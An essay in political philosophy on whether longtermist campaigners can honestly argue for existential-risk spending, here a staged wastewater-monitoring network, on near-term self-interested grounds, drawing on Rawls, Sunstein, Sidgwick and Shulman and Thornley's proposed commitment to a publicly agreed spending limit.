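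Shulman and Thornley's programme includes a wastewater-monitoring network. By an estimate they cite, it would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, or about $370 per American over ten years. Three people could support it for different reasons: a utilitarian who wants to protect the trillions of people who might live later, a Catholic who believes that God has made us responsible for preserving human life, and a self-interested taxpayer who doesn't want to die of an engineered virus. At $7 million a life, the network is worth $370 to the taxpayer if it lowers her chance of dying over the decade by more than one in 19,000.

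### Consensus, narrow agreement and truce

The philosopher John Rawls (1987) argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* that a democracy can't base its constitution on a general moral doctrine such as Catholicism, Kant's philosophy or utilitarianism. Free citizens will go on disagreeing about such doctrines, and only an oppressive state could make them stop. Rawls hoped that they could agree instead on principles of justice for their main institutions, with each citizen believing the principles are morally right for reasons that come from her own religion or philosophy. He called this an overlapping consensus.

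Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that depends on people's interests happening to coincide. In 1598 the Edict of Nantes ended decades of religious war in France by giving Protestants limited rights of worship. Louis XIV revoked it in 1685, when the Protestants no longer had the armies to defend it.

The utilitarian and the Catholic could form a small overlapping consensus if both believed that a government owes its citizens reasonable protection from deadly dangers. The taxpayer would not belong to it, because she supports the network only for her own safety and would lose interest if a company sold her a vaccine that worked against everything. She could join by deciding that the state should also protect people who can't afford the vaccine, as most real taxpayers probably think. Rawls was writing about constitutions, so applying his idea to a single public health programme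 stretches it somewhat.

His distinction is still relevant to the advice to talk about survival. Rawls notes that Thomas Hobbes, writing amid the religious and political conflicts of seventeenth-century England, appealed to people's fear of death because he saw no other common ground. Hobbes didn't believe people were entirely selfish, but he thought the assumption was accurate enough for his purpose. A campaigner who tells everyone that AI might kill them is making a similar choice. Rawls thought agreement based only on self-interest would always be fragile.

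The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, describes a more modest kind of agreement, which he calls incompletely theorised. People often agree on a particular question, and on a fairly narrow explanation for the answer, while leaving the deeper theory open. For example, they may agree to protect endangered species even though one believes in duties to nature, another worries about ecological stability, and a third hopes an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Judges rely on such agreements constantly because they have to decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues who hold different philosophies.

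Sunstein (1995) says in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. The network's three supporters might argue for years about what humanity's potential is, but they could still agree today to test the sewage of 200 cities, because early warning of a new virus saves lives.

Sunstein explains that he is interested in people who agree about particular cases but disagree about abstract principles, while Rawls was more interested in the reverse. The taxpayer can therefore join Sunstein's kind of agreement without changing her motives. This makes the agreement easier to reach, but the agreement doesn't settle what the three should do when someone proposes testing 400 cities.

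Vague laws carry a different danger. Legislators sometimes agree only on general words, such as a requirement that an agency provide "a margin of safety", and Sunstein points out that other people then have to decide what the words mean. If the three supporters voted for a law requiring "adequate protection against existential risk", the utilitarian might expect it to pay for underground refuges, while the taxpayer expected better hospitals. They would discover their disagreement only when officials wrote the regulations. If they voted instead for tests in 200 cities, each would know what the law would provide.

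### Are the near-term reasons enough?

The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, suspected that near-term arguments for existential risk work were too convenient. He roughly estimated that saving the equivalent of one living person's life costs $375 through AI safety, $450 through animal welfare, $1,000 through pandemic prevention and $4,500 through the best global health charities. The animal welfare figure depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering counts against a human life. The pandemic figure is optimistic because it assumes that the best work is about a hundred times more effective than the earlier estimate of $104,000 a life implies.

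Lifland concluded that errors that large prevent the figures from showing that someone who cares only about living people should strongly prioritise existential risk. A speaker who does prioritise it is probably relying on the value of future people. He said her pitch is therefore "intellectually dishonest to some extent" if she implies that concern for living people leads to the same priorities.

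Lifland was replying to Alexander, who had argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that the two approaches rarely recommend different things in practice. Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which global health charities could save for $30 million. He thought that $30 million spent on existential risk could probably achieve much more. Lifland doubted that this was obvious. At the same rate, cutting existential risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth $3 billion, only three times the most that one proposed fund would pay, and these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

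Alexander also questioned whether such comparisons mattered. He said an ordinary person's choice between stopping everyone she loves from dying and giving chickens bigger cages won't depend on cost-effectiveness figures. Effective altruists didn't follow the figures either, since they spent more on global health than on animals and AI combined. He saw longtermism as one of perhaps a dozen awkward philosophical questions that could change the result. His own concern rested on the simpler thought that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

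Lifland answered that the pitch would be less dishonest if campaigners included that thought, which Alexander's original post had left out. He seems right. Alexander's answer clears him of insincerity, because he believed, mistakenly, that the two approaches agreed. But it doesn't clear a campaigner who has worked through Lifland's figures and knows that her own priorities depend on future people.

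Whether she misleads anyone depends on what she claims. "This network is worth $370 of your taxes" can be true even if bednets save lives more cheaply, because the taxpayer isn't choosing between the two. But "Preventing extinction is the best thing you can do with your career" does require a comparison with alternatives such as bednets.

Lifland cares most about honesty towards people who might work on the risks, is less sure about donors, and is less sure still about policymakers. This is hard to defend as a ranking of who is owed the truth, because an official who believes a misleading argument will spend other people's money on it. But near-term reasons justify a good deal of government spending, so a campaigner who relies on them is less likely to mislead an official than to mislead a recruit.

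### Leaving out a reason and hiding an aim

Philosophers who think that laws need a public justification disagree about whether citizens must share the reasons for a law. The encyclopedia entry *Public Justification* contrasts "consensus" theorists, who require shared or accessible reasons, with "convergence" theorists, who allow citizens to have different reasons. For a convergence theorist, the network can be fully justified even if the utilitarian, the Catholic and the taxpayer each reject the others' arguments.

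They also disagree about sincerity. The philosopher Robert Audi has argued that citizens should not support a law restricting people's conduct unless an adequate secular reason motivates them to. Under a similar standard for the network, the utilitarian could campaign on the taxpayer's safety only if she cared enough about that safety to campaign for it. This seems too strict, since a surgeon who chose his profession for the salary can honestly tell a patient that she needs an operation. A more plausible requirement is that the speaker believes the reason she gives is good enough to justify what she proposes.

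By this standard, the utilitarian may leave out some of her reasons. She can tell the taxpayer that the network will detect new viruses early without mentioning people in the year 30,000. The taxpayer can still judge whether the network is worth her money, and nobody gives all their reasons for everything. The omission matters more if the utilitarian is applying for the job of deciding what the network looks for. She might concentrate on the few viruses that could kill everyone and neglect those most likely to kill the taxpayer. The taxpayer would want to know that before supporting the utilitarian's appointment.

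The utilitarian may also argue from beliefs she doesn't hold. Even if she is an atheist, she could tell the Catholic that Aquinas thought we have a natural duty to preserve life. In a later essay, *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls allowed this kind of argument, provided people were sincere and said openly that they didn't accept the premises. If she pretended to be a Catholic, she would be winning trust by deception rather than by the quality of her argument.

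Hiding an aim is much worse. Suppose the utilitarian wants the network mainly because its staff could later enforce a permanent ban on most biological research, and she tells voters that it is only an early-warning system. Everything she says about early warning may be true. But the taxpayer, who hopes the same research will cure her arthritis, would have voted against the plan if she had known about the ban.

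One participant in the discussion of *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* suggested that the most honest approach was to state both one's moral view and one's view of the risk, and hope to persuade people of at least a moderate version of either. That is good advice for a long conversation, but it would be unreasonable to require it of a leaflet, so long as the campaigner answers truthfully when asked why she cares.

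### Sidgwick's secret morality

Utilitarians have a particular reason to worry about hidden aims, because Henry Sidgwick, a leading utilitarian, defended secrecy in principle. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that if an act would do good only if hardly anyone knew about it, a utilitarian could be right to do it and to recommend it privately, even though it would be wrong to recommend it openly. Sidgwick saw that utilitarians would also have to keep this doctrine fairly secret. Philosophers call such a view an esoteric morality.

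Bernard Williams imagined a society in which an enlightened few understood the true moral theory and governed a population that followed simpler rules without knowing the rules' real purpose. He called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He objected partly because he thought people in a decent society should be able to understand the values on which their institutions rest.

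Longtermism is not generally an esoteric morality, because its supporters publish their arguments in bestselling books. Alexander said he wanted longtermist philosophers to explain what motivated them. But advisers would come close to Sidgwick's doctrine if they told voters that governments should spend only what citizens would pay for their own safety, while privately urging ministers to spend whatever it took to protect trillions of future people.

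A utilitarian could reply that such secrecy would be foolish, because the voters would probably find out and never trust her again. But her honesty would then depend on how likely they are to find out. Williams's objection would still apply if she were sure she could keep the secret.

### Goals and means

In his reply to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill raised a different worry about leaving longtermism out. He said he gets nervous about plans to promote something other than what we fundamentally care about, or a weaker version of it. When circumstances change, people who share the goal can choose new means, but people who have learned to support only the means may carry on with work that no longer helps, or abandon the cause.

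He gave two examples. People who hear that they should eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken. This would be a bad result for a campaigner who cares about animals, because farmers kill far more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. And after the campaigns against nuclear power in the 1970s, environmentalists came to hate what MacAskill considers one of the best clean technologies.

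He saw similar dangers in recruiting people through fear of AI. Someone who hears how powerful AI could become may decide that the chance to live for ever is worth a small risk of death, and try to speed up AI development. Other recruits might move to unrelated work if progress slowed and the danger seemed to recede. Recruits might also see no reason to prevent a future in which AI obeyed its owners but permanently locked in bad values, which MacAskill thinks could lose a large share of the future's expected value.

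He offered no evidence about how often recruits behave in these ways. His own preference for weak longtermism is open to a similar objection. He said that promoting it achieves almost everything that promoting the strong version would, because the two usually recommend the same actions at current levels of spending. But in the same reply he called the agreement between near-term and long-term views "very fragile", because it could easily change as more money arrived or the evidence shifted. The agreement between weak and strong longtermism could break down for the same reasons, though probably later.

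Agreeing only on means can also sometimes let people who distrust a goal work safely with those who hold it, because they agree exactly what they will do together. The taxpayer knows what a sewage test is, but if she signed up to "protecting the long-term future", she might find that she had endorsed the surveillance of every biologist in the country.

### When the taxpayer stops paying

To test how such an agreement might end, suppose the government can expand the network in stages. Each stage costs $100 billion over a decade, or $303 per American, and achieves half as much as the one before. The figures are invented. The third column values a statistical life at $7 million, and the last counts 10<sup>16</sup> future people equally.

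| Stage | Fall in each American's risk of death | Value to the taxpayer | Fall in the probability of extinction | Future lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.016 points | $1,120 | 4 in a million | 40 billion |
| Second | 0.008 points | $560 | 2 in a million | 20 billion |
| Third | 0.004 points | $280 | 1 in a million | 10 billion |
| Fourth | 0.002 points | $140 | 0.5 in a million | 5 billion |

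The taxpayer and the utilitarian both want the first two stages. The third would cost the taxpayer $303 for protection worth $280, so she refuses. The utilitarian still wants it, because it saves a future life for every $10. The Catholic has no formula for deciding, and may think the third $100 billion should go to feeding the hungry.

New evidence could end the agreement sooner. If scientists developed a cheap drug that halved each stage's value to the taxpayer, she would stop after the first.

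The utilitarian could truthfully tell the taxpayer that the first two stages of the network were worth the money for the taxpayer's own safety. The same leaflet would be false at the third stage, because the spending is now justified by the reason she left out, the benefit to later generations. She can instead tell the taxpayer that this stage costs $23 more than it is worth to the taxpayer herself, and ask whether she would give $23 over ten years for the sake of later generations. The taxpayer has been entirely selfish until now, but she might be willing.

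### A promise to stop

Shulman and Thornley want governments to decide in roughly this way, by adding citizens' altruistic willingness to pay to the cost-benefit test. If each citizen were willing to pay $5 a year, and nothing else used up the money, the government should build the third stage but not the fourth, which would need $163 from each American.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should commit themselves to this policy "as far as possible", in private as well as in public, and keep to it after governments have funded everything that passes. They reject lobbying for more once governments have adopted the policy, and they reject supporting it in public while privately pressing officials to go further. Longtermists may still try to persuade citizens to care more about the future, but they should not ask a government to spend more than those citizens are then willing to pay. Longtermists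 who followed this approach would have no esoteric doctrine to hide, because they could tell voters everything they told ministers.

One of Shulman and Thornley's reasons is that longtermists ought to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. Another is that people may reasonably fear longtermists who gain power without enough accountability, because such officials might impose heavy burdens on the living for the sake of the future. If the public excludes longtermists out of this fear, perhaps nobody will get even the first two stages built, and both present and future people will lose.

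Shulman and Thornley compare this to a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. A man whose car has broken down in the desert offers a passing driver a reward to take him home, where he keeps his money. Once home, he will have no selfish reason to pay. He can't lie convincingly, so if he is purely selfish, the driver will see that he won't pay and will leave him there. He gets home only if he can make himself someone who keeps such promises. Longtermists similarly need the public's trust now, and have to show that they will stop at the agreed limit later, when they may have the power to exceed it.

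Keeping the promise would also save money. Groups that lobby for opposing policies partly cancel out each other's efforts, and they could instead spend the money on projects both sides want.

Rawls's distinction between a truce and a consensus helps show how long the arrangement might last. If the utilitarian accepts the limit only because it is the best deal she can get, the arrangement is a truce, and she will have reason to break it when she becomes stronger. It becomes a consensus if she also believes that she would wrong her fellow citizens by spending their money on a cause they haven't accepted.

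### Whether anyone should believe it

A critic will point out that longtermists have an enormous incentive to cheat, since the third stage alone would save 10 billion future lives in expectation. But the first two stages save 60 billion, and the utilitarian could lose those as well. Suppose she secretly manoeuvres the third stage through, and the public cancels the whole network if it finds out. If *q* is the probability that this happens, cheating gains more than honesty only if

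(1 − *q*) × 70 billion > 60 billion,

which means that *q* must be below one in seven. As long as she will need the public's trust for other projects too, the size of the future gives her a strong reason to keep her word.

The promise is much less credible in an emergency. If the utilitarian thinks the next two years will decide whether humanity survives, she may expect the public to find out too late to cancel anything. People who believe that dangerous AI is close could easily reason like this. Only a conviction that cheating is wrong, or an institution that prevents it, would then hold her to the agreement.

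Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists defend the policy publicly now, build a reputation for cooperating with people who disagree with them, and help write the test into executive orders, statutes and other law. A statute is the most convincing of these, because it constrains officials who never made the promise. No organisation could make the promise on behalf of all longtermists, and outsiders can't easily check what an adviser says in a private meeting. A research institute or a foundation could at least bind its own staff and publish the advice it gives to governments.

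Even under a legal test, an official could still cheat easily by inflating an estimate. The third stage fails because it lowers each American's risk of death by only 0.004 percentage points. If she put the figure at 0.0044, she could approve the stage without openly breaking any rule, and hardly anyone could prove bad faith because such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten. The government would need analysts with no stake in the result to make the estimates, preferably including some who don't share her view of future people. These analysts would also protect her from an opponent who halved the estimate for the second stage to block it.
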